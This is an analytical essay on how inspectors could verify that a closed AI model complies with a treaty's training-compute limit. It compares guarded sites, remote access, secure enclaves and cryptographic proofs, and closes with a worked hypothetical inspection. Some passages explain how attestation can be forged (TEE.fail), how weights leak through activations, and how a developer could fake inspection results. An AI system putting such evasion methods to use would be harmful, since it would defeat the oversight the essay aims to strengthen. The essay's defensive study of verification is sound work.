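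*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two of the pilots that have started since then. Amodo is building a system on one rack of Nvidia chips that records network traffic and re-runs a model's outputs to check them. Lucid Computing, a startup, operates racks of servers for a government-funded team to attack, and that team publishes both its failures and its successes. Both projects could supply parts for a jointly guarded site, but neither tests how inspectors from one country would work on another country's secret model while that country's guards watch the door.

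The computers for one site would be fairly cheap. Baker and colleagues cite a price of $30,000 for Nvidia's H100 chip, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. Loading 2 terabytes of weights takes 25 of these chips, which means four servers of eight. The 32 chips would cost just under $1 million. Fine-tuning the whole model by the usual method would take about 200 chips, which would cost $6 million.

People would cost more over time. Keeping one guard post staffed around the clock takes about five people. If each side had two posts and paid each guard $100,000 a year, the guards would cost $2 million a year. Ten analysts would add at most $1.3 million if paid like nuclear and chemical inspectors, or at least $5 million if paid like senior AI engineers. On these rough assumptions, staffing six sites with analysts paid like engineers would cost about $42 million a year. That is around half the OPCW's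 budget but very little compared with the cost of training frontier models.

Cost is therefore unlikely to be the main objection. Developers would still worry about leaking know-how and losing the time of engineers who had to help the inspectors. A home state would have to accept foreign computers close to one of its most valuable companies, and anyone who remembers the weapons inspections in Iraq will ask whether the racks also hold spying equipment. Wasil and colleagues add that governments' tolerance for intrusive inspections could depend on how much they distrust one another.

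The accusing state would have objections too. Most of the leading AI chips are American designs, so China might doubt the results of an inspection in California even if the inspecting body owned the machines. Building the same cluster in China might require an American export licence. And because the developer's side would control what left the site, it could delay an embarrassing result by claiming that the result contained a secret. The agreement should therefore guarantee the release of a short verdict in a fixed form, even if the supporting details are withheld.

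Rivals may also prefer to inspect each other directly. In the treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, bilateral agreements relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time. Under the 1987 missile treaty, some 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah. The American presence in Votkinsk lasted 13 years. A permanent site at each leading AI developer would cost more than occasional visits, but it would solve the problem of the 108-hour delay, because the developer could load every large model into the guarded room as soon as training ended, before any accusation.

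## Analysing the weights remotely or inside a secure enclave

Inspectors can analyse the weights without going near them, by sending a question or a program to the machine that holds them and receiving only the answer. This is probably the easiest arrangement for a home state to accept, since no foreign expert enters the building or sees an engineer's screen. But the inspectors then rely on the machine, and on whoever controls it, to run the right test on the right model. Secure enclaves are supposed to reduce that reliance. In August 2026 Google announced that outsiders had tested one of its closed models inside an enclave. Ten months earlier, however, university researchers had shown that someone with physical access to such a machine could forge its guarantees.

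### What a remote interface gives away

The simplest interface is the one customers use, and the developer can add token probabilities to it. Like Casper and colleagues, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that outside evaluations should go deeper and examine a model's internals. They also want remote evaluations to protect both the evaluators and the developer's data.

Activations are more useful to a forensic analyst, but they can give away the weights. Much of what a layer does is a single multiplication, y = Wx, where x is the list of activations going in, y is the list coming out and W is a table of weights. Suppose that W has two rows and two columns. If the input (1, 0) produces the output (3, 5), the first column of W must be 3 and 5, and the input (0, 1) would reveal the second column. Inspectors can't choose a model's internal activations so neatly, but they don't need to. If they collect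 enough independent inputs as the columns of a table X, and the matching outputs as the columns of Y, then

W = YX⁻¹

Recovering the weights of a layer with 10,000 inputs takes the activations from about 10,000 tokens, or some 7,500 words of text. Rounding would make the recovered weights slightly inexact. Casper and colleagues warned of this kind of leak from interfaces that return weights multiplied by activations.

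The volume of data is also a problem. In a model with 100 layers and 10,000 two-byte activations per layer, one token produces 2 megabytes of activations. A million tokens produce 2 terabytes, as much as the weights of a trillion-parameter model. A full set of gradients has one number for every weight, so it is as large as the model.

Even token probabilities reveal something about the weights. In 2024 researchers recovered the whole final layer of two of OpenAI's older, smaller models by querying its public interface, for less than $20. OpenAI changed the interface afterwards.

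It is safer for inspectors to submit a program that runs where the weights are stored and returns a short result. Researchers already work this way with open models. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a service based at Northeastern University, runs their experiments on the internals of models too large for their own machines. A forensic program could measure how well a model predicts a million tokens of suspect text and return a single number.

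| Interface | What the developer can log | What it can filter or refuse | Forensic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Prompts and answers | Prompts it finds suspicious, or too many of them | Rough size, some tests of ancestry |
| Token probabilities | Every text the inspectors test | Probabilities of all but the likeliest tokens | Tests for particular data and for distillation |
| Activations and gradients | The texts and the layers requested | Layers it considers secret, large transfers | Internal traces, such as expert routing |
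| Submitted programs | The program, its inputs and its results | Any program or result | Most tests that read the weights |

The developer can learn from the logs what the inspectors suspect, as it can when they work on its premises. If it sees them testing a collection of virology papers, it could delete the records of where it got the papers. The European Commission can require developers to disable logging, but inspectors working remotely would have to trust the developer to comply. They could instead hide the suspect collection among 19 others that do not interest them. That would require 20 times as much computation, which is feasible for a test that takes minutes.

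Inspectors may not notice if a developer alters an answer, though they will notice if it refuses a request. A developer using its own machine could run the inspectors' program on a different model, or change the result before sending it. A hash comparison would not help, because the same machine could report the right hash while using the wrong file.

### How an enclave session works

An enclave is meant to let people trust a program's result without trusting the machine's operator. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign statements about the software it is running. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The chip also encrypts the enclave's memory, using a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave shuts down.

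This protects one user from the company that operates the computer. An inspection has two users who also need protection from each other. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out a procedure for this, which they designed for safety tests. A forensic session could follow it quite closely:

1. The developer and the inspecting body agree on the program and on the form of the result. The developer can supply a mock model, with the same interface but meaningless weights, so that the inspectors can test their code.
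2. The developer encrypts the weights, and the inspecting body encrypts its test texts.
3. One side starts the enclave. As each layer of software loads, the machine records its hash.
4. The chip signs a report containing the hashes, a fresh random number from the side asking for the report, and a public key that the enclave has just created.
5. Each side checks the signature, the random number and the hashes. The random number shows that the report isn't an old one.
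6. If everything matches, each side uses the enclave's public key to send in the key to its own files. Only the enclave can read these messages.
7. Both sides approve the program, and the enclave decrypts the files and runs it. The agreed result goes to the agreed recipients, and the enclave shuts down.

The party that starts the enclave can also switch it off, but the procedure gives that party no other privilege. A developer that starts the enclave could therefore stop a test it disliked, though the inspectors would know.

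Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave services, calls a similar arrangement a "verifiable clean room". In it, an AI laboratory supplies its weights and the code to run them, and an auditor supplies a dataset and the test code.

The hashes are of little use unless both sides know what software they correspond to. Trask and colleagues recommend reproducible builds, so that anyone can turn the published source code into the same files and get the same hashes. British reviewers of Huawei's equipment were unable to do this for years. The chip's lowest-level software is closed-source, so everyone has to trust the manufacturer for that part.

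Attestation also proves only what code a machine has loaded, not that the code is correct, a distinction drawn in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's enclave technology. Meta built an enclave system to process WhatsApp messages without being able to read them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that auditors found 28 issues in it, eight of them serious enough that attackers might have bypassed its privacy protections. Inspectors writing a forensic program in a hurry during a treaty dispute could easily make worse mistakes than Meta, which had a large engineering team and commissioned a review.

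The procedure is harder to follow when either side wants to hide part of its code. A developer's code for running a model may contain trade secrets, and an evaluator may not want to reveal how a test works. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code if the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. None of those functions can send data out of the enclave, so the hidden code can't either.

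This protects secrets, but it doesn't guarantee correct results. Hidden code that uses only permitted additions and multiplications could still lower the probabilities the model assigns to certain texts, making them look unfamiliar. A benchmark evaluator may worry most about leaked questions, but for a treaty a false result matters more. Inspectors should therefore read all the code that connects the weights to the result, or at least include controls. These could be famous texts, which are almost certainly in a large model's training data, and texts the inspectors wrote that morning, which are not. If the model appears to assign similar probabilities to both, someone has probably interfered with the test.

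### The 2024 trial with GPT-2

The first trial across two organisations used no secret models or data. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for working on data without seeing it, ran the trial in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a public model from 2019, as a stand-in for its own models. The institute supplied five rows from a public biology dataset.

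The test ran on Microsoft's cloud, in a rented enclave that combined an AMD processor with an Nvidia H100 chip. A researcher wrote the test using mock versions of the model and the data. Both organisations read and signed the code before the real model and data went into the enclave. Microsoft and Nvidia ran the services that checked the attestation.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the participants spent the rest of the time reaching agreement. At that pace, six rounds of forensic tests would take a little under three hours. Two rival governments would take much longer, because each would want its own experts to check every new program for hidden tricks.

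The trial also left important problems unsolved. The researcher could see the model's full architecture, which a frontier developer would want to hide. Trask and colleagues warned that in a large cluster, the timing of messages between chips might reveal information about the model. Because both the model and the data were public, neither organisation had to decide whether it trusted the enclave with anything valuable.

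### The Google pilot

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on 27 August that outsiders had tested a closed Google model without seeing its weights or showing Google their prompts. Google wanted to prevent benchmark contamination, in which a model scores well because its training data included the questions.

The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Google describes it as frontier-class, although it was the cheapest model in the Gemini 2.5 family and newer models had overtaken it. Still, its weights were a commercial secret, and the test questions were also secret.

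Two organisations ran the tests. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), whose staff include Brundage, used prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces AI benchmarks. These prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own unreleased prompts to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

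The enclave ran on Google's cloud, with one Nvidia H100 chip and an Intel processor that encrypted its memory. Google streamed in the weights, and OpenMined's PySyft software handled the submission and approval of code. AVERI encrypted its prompts and decrypted the model's answers, which its own staff assessed. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see the weights, and that Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses. Trask and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that enclaves slow computation by less than 5 per cent, and they think legal agreements and code reviews are now the main bottleneck.

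They acknowledge three shortcomings. First, Gemini relies on Google's private software, and rewriting it to use only open-source parts would have been too much work for the project. The evaluators therefore could not inspect everything that ran, and the approved list could not cover all of it. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Second, although the source code of the enclave's operating system is open, outsiders could not rebuild the system and get identical files, because each build uses private signing keys. Third, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

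Google owned the model, housed the machine, wrote some of the hidden code and vouched for the attestation. That is tolerable in a voluntary test, where Google would gain little by cheating and a lot from a credible score. But if a rival government had accused Google of breaking a treaty, Google itself would have supplied almost every part of the guarantee.

The US government is also investing in the approach. In March 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed a research agreement with OpenMined on testing AI systems while keeping the models, data or benchmarks confidential. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) gives national security as one reason for confidentiality and says the work should inform voluntary standards, but doesn't mention international inspections. American backing might help persuade the US government to accept an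 enclave inspection, but it could make the Chinese government less willing to accept one.

### Replacing prompts with forensic tests

Both trials measured how a model answered prompts, but a program inside an enclave can also read the weights directly. Trask and colleagues include work with activations and token probabilities among the tests for which evaluators currently need the weights. A forensic analysis would still differ from the trials in several ways.

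Counting the active parameters would require more access to the model's structure, because the program has to know how the model routes each token. A developer might want to redact that information.

A forensic program can load a model one layer at a time, so it needs much less memory than a company serving the model to customers, which has to keep all of it loaded. The pilot used one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes, but if it has 100 layers of equal size, each takes up 20 gigabytes, and the pilot's chip could calculate an eigenvalue profile of the whole model.

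The same method works for token probabilities. The program runs a million tokens of text through the first layer, stores the activations, loads the second layer and continues. With 10,000 activations per token, the stored results take up another 20 gigabytes, which still fits. If 50 billion parameters are active for each token, the computation takes about 10¹⁷ operations, or roughly six minutes on an H100 running at 30 per cent of its peak speed. Reading the weights over a 10-gigabit connection would take longer. Someone would first have to adapt the developer's code to load one layer at a time.

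Rerunning segments of training would require a cluster. Even a thousandth of a large run could occupy eleven servers for four days, and the enclaves on those servers would have to exchange data over encrypted connections. Trask and colleagues describe enclaves spread over many machines as their next milestone.

To investigate ancestry, an inspector may need to compare two closed models that belong to different companies, perhaps in different countries. Only an enclave allows this without showing either model to the inspectors or the other company. Each company could send its weights to the same enclave, and the program would report only how similar they were. However, both companies would have to trust the same machine.

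Investigations would also move in small steps. In the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, both sides must approve the code before it runs, so an analyst who wants to follow up an odd result has to show the developer a new program. The inspectors could keep some secrecy by asking for approval of one general program, such as "report the average surprise for each of 20 texts", and changing only the encrypted texts. This would work for tests of training data but not for a kind of test that nobody had foreseen.

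Forensic analysis would at least produce less output than the pilots did. AVERI's staff received the model's full answers, whereas a forensic finding may be a single number, so a strict output limit would cause little trouble.

### TEE.fail

All of this depends on the chip's keys staying secret. On 28 October 2025 academic researchers, mostly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, disclosed an attack called TEE.fail, after "trusted execution environment", the technical term for an enclave. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reported that the attack requires physical access to the machine and equipment costing less than $1,000. The researchers extracted secret keys from current, fully updated Intel and AMD systems. With a stolen attestation key, they could produce reports that passed verification even though the protection was gone. They could also run programs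 outside the enclave while appearing to satisfy Nvidia's checks, because those checks rely on the processor next to the AI chip.

The manufacturers did not dispute the findings. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said the company had no plans for a fix because its technology was never meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) took the same position. In a related notice, Intel (2025) advised people who rely on an enclave to find out how well its owner protects the machine.

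In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) objects to manufacturers excluding physical attacks from what their enclaves promise to stop, because physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". *AMD SEV-SNP* supports the manufacturers' position and treats such attacks as confirmation that AMD was right to exclude them.

The disagreement is partly about who the customer is. A bank that rents a machine from a large cloud company mainly fears hackers and dishonest employees, and can reasonably assume that the company won't take its own servers apart. An inspector can't assume that a developer accused of breaking a treaty will leave its servers intact. Schneier's argument is therefore stronger for inspections, whatever manufacturers promise in their specifications.

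Since then, progress has come mostly from documenting machines and much less from improving their hardware. Intel (2026) describes an optional mode, available on some chips, that detects changes to data in memory. Intel had earlier recommended it against a related attack, but did not offer it as a fix for TEE.fail. Sakurai (2026) judged in *TEE Anchor* that waiting for robust hardware fixes was not realistic as of 2026.

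An ordinary attestation report shows that a chip is genuine and what it is running, but not whose building it is in. Engineers have therefore worked on proving who owns a machine. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), still a draft as of July 2026, proposes a format in which an owner signs a statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to it. A verifier would compare the identity number in that statement with the one in the attestation report. Sakurai, of the Japanese company Acompany, built a similar system that covers Intel, AMD and Arm designs and adds only about five milliseconds to each Intel check. Sakurai also describes the Proof of Cloud Alliance, which keeps a shared register of where machines are. Members may have to witness a machine in person, and a majority must approve each new entry.

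These systems would stop a thief from passing off a machine in a garage as one in a guarded data centre. They assume that the registered owner is honest, and Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the owner's machines. If the owner is the developer under investigation, a signed statement of ownership only confirms that the developer has the machine.

### Who houses the machine

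Whoever houses the enclave is better placed to compromise it. If it is at the developer's site, the inspectors can't be sure the result is genuine. A developer that had extracted an attestation key could run the inspectors' program on a different model, or not run it at all, and send back a report that looked valid. It could also read the test texts. Moving the enclave to the inspecting body's building removes that danger, but someone there could open the machine and take the weights. This would leave the developer almost as exposed as if it had handed over a copy.

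| Who houses the enclave | Who could attack the hardware | What they could gain |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer or its home state | A forged result and the inspectors' test texts |
| The inspecting body | Its staff or the host country's spies | The weights |
| A commercial cloud company | The company or its government | Either of these |
| Both sides, at a jointly guarded site | Someone who gets past both sides' guards | Either of these |

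The largest cloud companies would be hard to accept as neutral hosts because they are American or Chinese, and several develop frontier models themselves. A company from a third country would need enough suitable chips and strong enough security. It would also become a target for both sides' intelligence services.

The chips raise a similar difficulty. Trask and colleagues say that an enclave's guarantees hold if the cloud operator and the chip manufacturer are unlikely to collude. In an inspection of an American developer on an American cloud, both companies would be subject to the government under suspicion. Beijing might also fear that an intelligence agency had obtained the manufacturer's signing keys, which would let the agency forge reports without touching a machine. The Chinese company Hygon makes processors with a comparable feature, but Washington would have the same doubts about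 them.

Repeating some of the tests elsewhere would make forgery riskier. Suppose inspectors run 20 tests in the developer's enclave and then repeat five of them, chosen at random, at a jointly guarded site. If the developer forged one result, the inspectors have a 25 per cent chance of repeating that test. If it forged ten, the chance of missing all of them is below 2 per cent. But a developer may need to forge only the one result that would expose it, so the inspectors should always repeat the tests that matter most to their finding.

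An enclave could also run inside the jointly guarded site. Anyone trying to steal the weights would then have to get past both the guards and the chip's protections, and the inspectors would have a second reason to believe the result. But this would give up the main advantage of working remotely, which is not having to build such a site.

### Cryptography instead of trusted chips

Some cryptographic methods need no trusted hardware, but their main drawback for AI models is the amount of computation they take. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May 2026 event where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed some of these methods, along with enclaves and re-running computations.

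A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing some of the numbers in it. The developer first commits to its weights, much as it would deposit a hash. It then runs the inspectors' test and produces a proof that the result came from the committed weights. The inspectors can check the proof on a small computer in seconds. Even someone who broke into every chip in the developer's data centre could not produce a convincing proof of a false result.

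In 2024 a system called zkLLM took under 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, and a pass can cover about 2,000 tokens of text. Karvonen and colleagues cited an estimate of 18 days for a single 2,000-token answer, which appears to count a separate proof for every token the model writes. A forensic test for training data can be faster because it scores text that already exists, so one proof can cover all 2,000 tokens.

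A test that used 1,000 such texts would take about ten days on one machine. If the time grows in proportion to the arithmetic, a model with 50 billion active parameters would need about 40 days on one machine, or one day on 40 machines, which would be feasible for an inspectorate. But the method may not scale as smoothly to a model with a trillion total parameters. The developer would also have to reveal the architecture, which zkLLM doesn't hide, and would see the test texts, because it runs the calculation.

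Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data, so the developer can run the model on the inspectors' texts without being able to read them. The inspectors encrypt the texts before sending them, and only they can decrypt the answers. In December 2025, a system called Cerium took a little over two minutes for one pass through a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, using several AI chips. Without encryption, one chip does this in a fraction of a second. The method also doesn't, on its own, prevent the developer from running the wrong model.

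With secure multi-party computation, several computers each hold a share of the weights and the texts that is meaningless on its own, and they calculate the answer together. In 2023 a system called PUMA needed about five minutes to produce one token from a 7-billion-parameter model on three computers. Its security depends on all three following the procedure and no two pooling their shares, because any two could together reconstruct the weights.

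| Method | What stays secret | Does it prove the result? | Model size in the demonstration | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | Weights | Yes, for the committed weights | 13 billion parameters (2024) | Under 15 minutes a pass |
| Homomorphic encryption | Test texts and answers | No | 8 billion parameters (2025) | About two minutes a pass |
| Multi-party computation | Weights and test texts | Only if every computer follows the rules | 7 billion parameters (2023) | About five minutes a token |

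A trillion-parameter model is about 77 times as large as the largest model in the table. Researchers have been quickly reducing the computation these methods need, so the times will probably soon look slow. Combining the methods could in principle both hide the texts from the developer and prove the result to the inspectors, but it would multiply the computation needed.

An inspectorate could start by running most tests in an enclave and demanding a zero-knowledge proof only for the few results that decided the case or that a government disputed. The developer would not know in advance which results it would have to prove. If its enclave had reported a false result, tampering with the hardware would not help the developer produce the proof.

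## Choosing an arrangement: a worked case

In this hypothetical case, twelve states, none of them military rivals, have agreed that no developer may use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model. A developer in one of these states sells access to a closed model with one trillion parameters. The developer has declared that 50 billion of these parameters are active and that it trained the model on 30 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 9 × 10²⁴ training operations for these figures, just under the limit.

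The treaty's inspecting body also collects records of chip use because, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board noted, computing power is easier to monitor than data or algorithms. According to these records, 20,000 of the developer's chips were in use for 35 days. If each chip ran at 30 per cent of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, together they could have carried out about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The declared run accounts for only a little over 17 of the 35 days.

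The remaining days may have an innocent explanation, but the developer might also have understated the active parameters or the training tokens, or started from an undeclared earlier model. Under this treaty, computation spent on an earlier model counts towards the limit.

The case rests on some further assumptions:

- The inspecting body has 60 days to report.
- When training ended, the developer deposited hashes of the finished weights and of 2,000 checkpoints. It kept the checkpoints, the training code and a record of the data order.
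- It also kept a small random sample of customers' requests and the model's answers.
- The parties have already built a jointly guarded site near the developer, with eleven servers of eight chips each.
- If training records are missing, unexplained chip time counts against the limit unless the developer can show what the chips were doing.

The 60-day period comes from the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force. Under the treaty, a council of member states can extend the period by up to 70 days (CTBTO, 2023). Developers would probably resist the checkpoint requirement most, because 2,000 checkpoints could take up 32 petabytes.

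### Five ways to examine the model

Inspectors could use a remote interface to estimate the total number of parameters, but nobody disputes that number. They could also look for related models. *TokenPrint* (2026) describes a fingerprint based on a model's outputs, tested on 32 models with known relationships. The fingerprint placed each of DeepSeek's R1 distillations within a small group of relatives, but did not reliably distinguish the exact parent from close alternatives. A similar result here would justify further investigation but would not be enough to support an accusation.

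A program in an enclave could count the active parameters and compare the weights with those of the developer's declared models. It could also re-run logged answers to check that customers are served from the same file. One chip is enough for this if it loads the model a layer at a time. Replaying the training needs a cluster, and Trask and colleagues have not yet extended their method to clusters, so the number of training tokens would remain unverified. They also plan to add software that hides a model's architecture, which would weaken one of the home state's objections.

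The developer's own 20,000 chips could replay the training between two checkpoints in about 13 minutes. But a dishonest developer knows what each replay should produce and could return the stored checkpoint without running the replay. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside laboratory and data-centre staff, question them and examine the hardware. It argues that this would make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. The argument is more convincing for inspectors who are present during training than for a team that arrives afterwards.

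At the jointly guarded site, each replay would take about two days, so 14 would take four weeks. If a fifth of the segments were false, 14 random replays would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one. A developer could try to hide the extra training in fewer segments, but the weights would then change suspiciously fast there. Inspectors could look for such jumps across the whole record without replaying it.

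*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on verification between rival states, suggests how such a site could use fast chips that the inspectors do not trust. A small computer that they do trust gives the fast chips the inputs to a calculation but withholds the developer's claimed result, so the chips cannot copy it. The draft also recommends splitting the outgoing optical fibre so that both sides see the same data. The developer can then check that nothing extra leaves, and the inspectors can check that nobody has altered the result.

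Custody transfer would let analysts run the same tests in their own laboratory and repeat them later. New methods might eventually make a transfer worthwhile. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) compares a model's initial and final checkpoints to find text resembling its training data. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) describes software that reads weights to predict the mix of training data and identify which weights fine-tuning has changed, though only in small models built for the purpose. Neither method estimates the number of training tokens, so in this case analysts could learn nothing from a copy that they could not learn at the guarded site.

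Handing over a copy also has little precedent. Trask and colleagues say that some evaluators get direct access to weights for high-stakes safety tests, but they know of no outside evaluator who has received an unprotected copy of a frontier model just to keep test questions secret.

| Arrangement | What it can settle here | Worst loss | Who must trust whom | Preparation | Likely home-state objection |
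|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access | Rough total size, possible relatives | Someone trains an imitation on the answers | Inspectors trust the developer's machine | An interface that returns token probabilities | Mild: too many queries |
| Secure enclave | Active parameters, link to the public service, descent from declared models | Stolen weights or a forged result, depending on the host | Both sides trust the chip manufacturer and the host | Agreed programs, software that both sides can check, a secure host | The programs may reveal the architecture |
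| Developer's machines | Every question, if the developer is honest | Leaked know-how, or a false clearance | Inspectors trust the equipment; the developer trusts the inspectors' discretion | Separate storage for unrelated files, rules for visits | Foreign inspectors will see unrelated secrets |
| Jointly guarded site | Every question, using a sample of the training record | Stolen weights and training methods | Each side trusts its own guards and equipment | A finished site, adapted code, rehearsals | Foreign computers may contain spying equipment |
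| Custody transfer | The same, with later retests | Permanent loss of control over the model | The developer and home state trust the inspecting body, its staff and its host country | A laboratory that can withstand state attackers | The weights leave the country |

### Moving up one step at a time

The chemical weapons and test-ban treaties both tell inspectors to start with the least intrusive methods. For AI models, a workable version of this rule is that inspectors may ask for more access only if they can name an unanswered question and a test that could answer it. The invented case might then run as follows:

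1. **Days 1 to 4: explanation.** The inspecting body orders the developer to preserve its records and gives it 72 hours to explain the chip use. The developer says the chips were serving customers. Usage records support this for five days, leaving nearly 13 unexplained, enough for about 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations. A full explanation would have ended the inquiry.
2. **Days 5 to 10: remote tests.** The model's estimated size fits the declaration, but its answers resemble those of the developer's older models. Inspectors need the weights to find out whether it descends from one of them and how many parameters are active.
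3. **Days 11 to 17: enclave.** The file matches the deposited hash and reproduces the logged answers. It has 50 billion active parameters, as declared, and does not appear to descend from any declared model. A count of 100 billion would have put the total at 1.8 × 10²⁵, and the inspectors could have reported a violation. They still need to know whether the training record is complete.
4. **Days 18 to 46: jointly guarded site.** Inspectors test the first checkpoint. A model with random weights can only guess, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens its average surprise should be about ln 100,000, or 11.5. The result is 2.4, which means that the developer started from a model that somebody had already trained. The 14 replays match the rest of the record.

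The inspectors do not ask for a copy, because no remaining question requires one. They report that the developer left out an earlier stage of training. Adding the unexplained chip time to the declared run gives about 1.55 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the limit.

The finding that a stage is missing is stronger than the estimated total, because the checkpoint is evidence of that stage, while the total assumes that the chips were training the earlier model during the unexplained days. The developer could still produce evidence that the chips were used for something else, but if it can't, the time counts against it under the treaty.

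The sequence leaves out the developer's own machines. Using them would expose more know-how than using the enclave and produce weaker evidence than using the guarded site, so they make sense mainly where no such site exists. Inspectors could still interview staff at any stage.

Following the steps rigidly would also waste time. The test on the first checkpoint takes minutes, and the enclave could have run it in the second week. Inspectors should be free to run a quick test early if it exposes little more than the tests already approved.

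### Would the delay help a cheat?

A developer with 20,000 chips would need just over 17 days to train a replacement model that complied with the limit. In this case the inspectors do not open the training records until day 18. Without hashes deposited in advance, a dishonest developer could use the time taken by the early steps to prepare a model and records that would pass every later step.

The deposited hashes prevent this, because the replacement would not match them. Without hashes, it would be better to load the weights and records into the guarded site on the first day and seal them there. Inspectors could then take the same steps, opening the sealed material only when they needed it to answer a named question. Even this might be too late if the developer had learned of the suspicion weeks earlier.

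Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when they lose track of material. In early 2026 the IAEA warned that a "loss of continuity of knowledge" in Iran needed urgent attention, according to CFJC Today's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*.

Another objection is that every step gives the home state a new chance to refuse. The test-ban treaty offers a partial solution. An inspection needs approval from at least 30 of the council's 51 members, who have 96 hours to decide. The inspectors send a progress report within 25 days, and the inspection then continues unless a majority votes to stop it. Drilling, which is more intrusive, needs a separate majority vote.

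An AI agreement could similarly use one vote to authorise every step up to the guarded site and require another for custody transfer. The home state could not then reopen negotiations before each step. It could still refuse access, but doing so would violate a decision the council had already made.

### Changing one assumption at a time

If the parties were rival powers, the jointly guarded site would still be the best choice, and they should probably turn to it almost immediately. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that rival governments are unlikely to trust commercial manufacturers to resist foreign governments, or even their own. An enclave's result would therefore persuade few people on the other side. Custody transfer would not be an option for a current model.

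Rivals might also avoid the problem by choosing a limit that needs no access to models, much as the 1963 test ban avoided inspections. According to an article in War on the Rocks, monitoring the computing resources used for training is the most straightforward option for AI. Such monitoring could detect the unexplained 13 days in the invented case but could not establish what the developer had trained.

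The site assumed here would also take time to develop. Shih and colleagues describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. IFP, an American policy institute, recommended in August 2026 that the US government and industry set up a consortium to build test facilities and a fully verifiable data centre. It also wants the US government to use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures. If rival powers reached an agreement before any of this was ready, they would have to choose between weaker evidence and a riskier form of access.

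The choice changes if the inspecting body is a regional regulator and the developer is foreign. The regulator could not put guards and computers in the developer's home state without that state's consent, and it might not have the chip records that started this inquiry. It would probably use an enclave in its own territory and supplement it with employee-level access to the developer's machines. It would have to request the training records separately.

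According to the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, Article 92 of the AI Act lets the EU's AI Office start with a structured dialogue with the developer, much like the explanation stage above. Even before formal proceedings begin, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious harm and initial evidence of a violation. This gives a foreign developer a strong reason to cooperate, but it does not help if the developer's home state forbids it.

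A state programme would be harder to inspect than a company. It might have no customers, and so no public service or usage logs to compare with the weights. The government that the inspectors suspected would control any enclave on the programme's premises. The jointly guarded site remains the best choice, but the state could classify the model and refuse to send it there.

Outside evidence would then matter more. MIRI points out that whistleblower programmes have helped to expose misconduct in other sensitive industries. But an employee of a secret state programme would run a much greater personal risk and might be prosecuted for spying.

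If the weights were already public, custody would be the obvious choice. Inspectors could download the file, check it against the deposited hash and let several laboratories examine it at once. But the developer's data, training code and checkpoints would still be secret, including the first checkpoint, which decided the invented case. The inspectors would therefore still need the guarded site for the training records.

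### What to conclude from a refusal

How much a refusal reveals depends on how often an honest developer, or its home state, would refuse the same request. If v is the chance of a violation before the request, r the chance that a violator refuses and h the chance that an honest party refuses, then after a refusal the chance of a violation is

P = vr / [vr + (1 − v)h]

Suppose that the prior probability of a violation, v, is 30 per cent and that violators refuse requests 80 per cent of the time. If honest parties refuse custody transfer 60 per cent of the time, a refusal raises the probability of a violation only to 36 per cent. If honest parties refuse an enclave test just 5 per cent of the time, a refusal raises that probability to 87 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate another advantage of starting with modest requests. Honest parties have fewer reasons to refuse them,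 so a refusal is stronger evidence of a violation.

The inspecting body should also consider what the state offers instead. The CTBTO text requires a state that restricts access to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate compliance by other means. The inspectors' report must describe the access they received, any alternatives the state offered and how far it cooperated. If an alternative answers the named question, the inspecting body should not count the refusal against the state. If the state offers nothing useful by the deadline, it has breached its duty to cooperate, but this does not prove that the developer exceeded the training limit.

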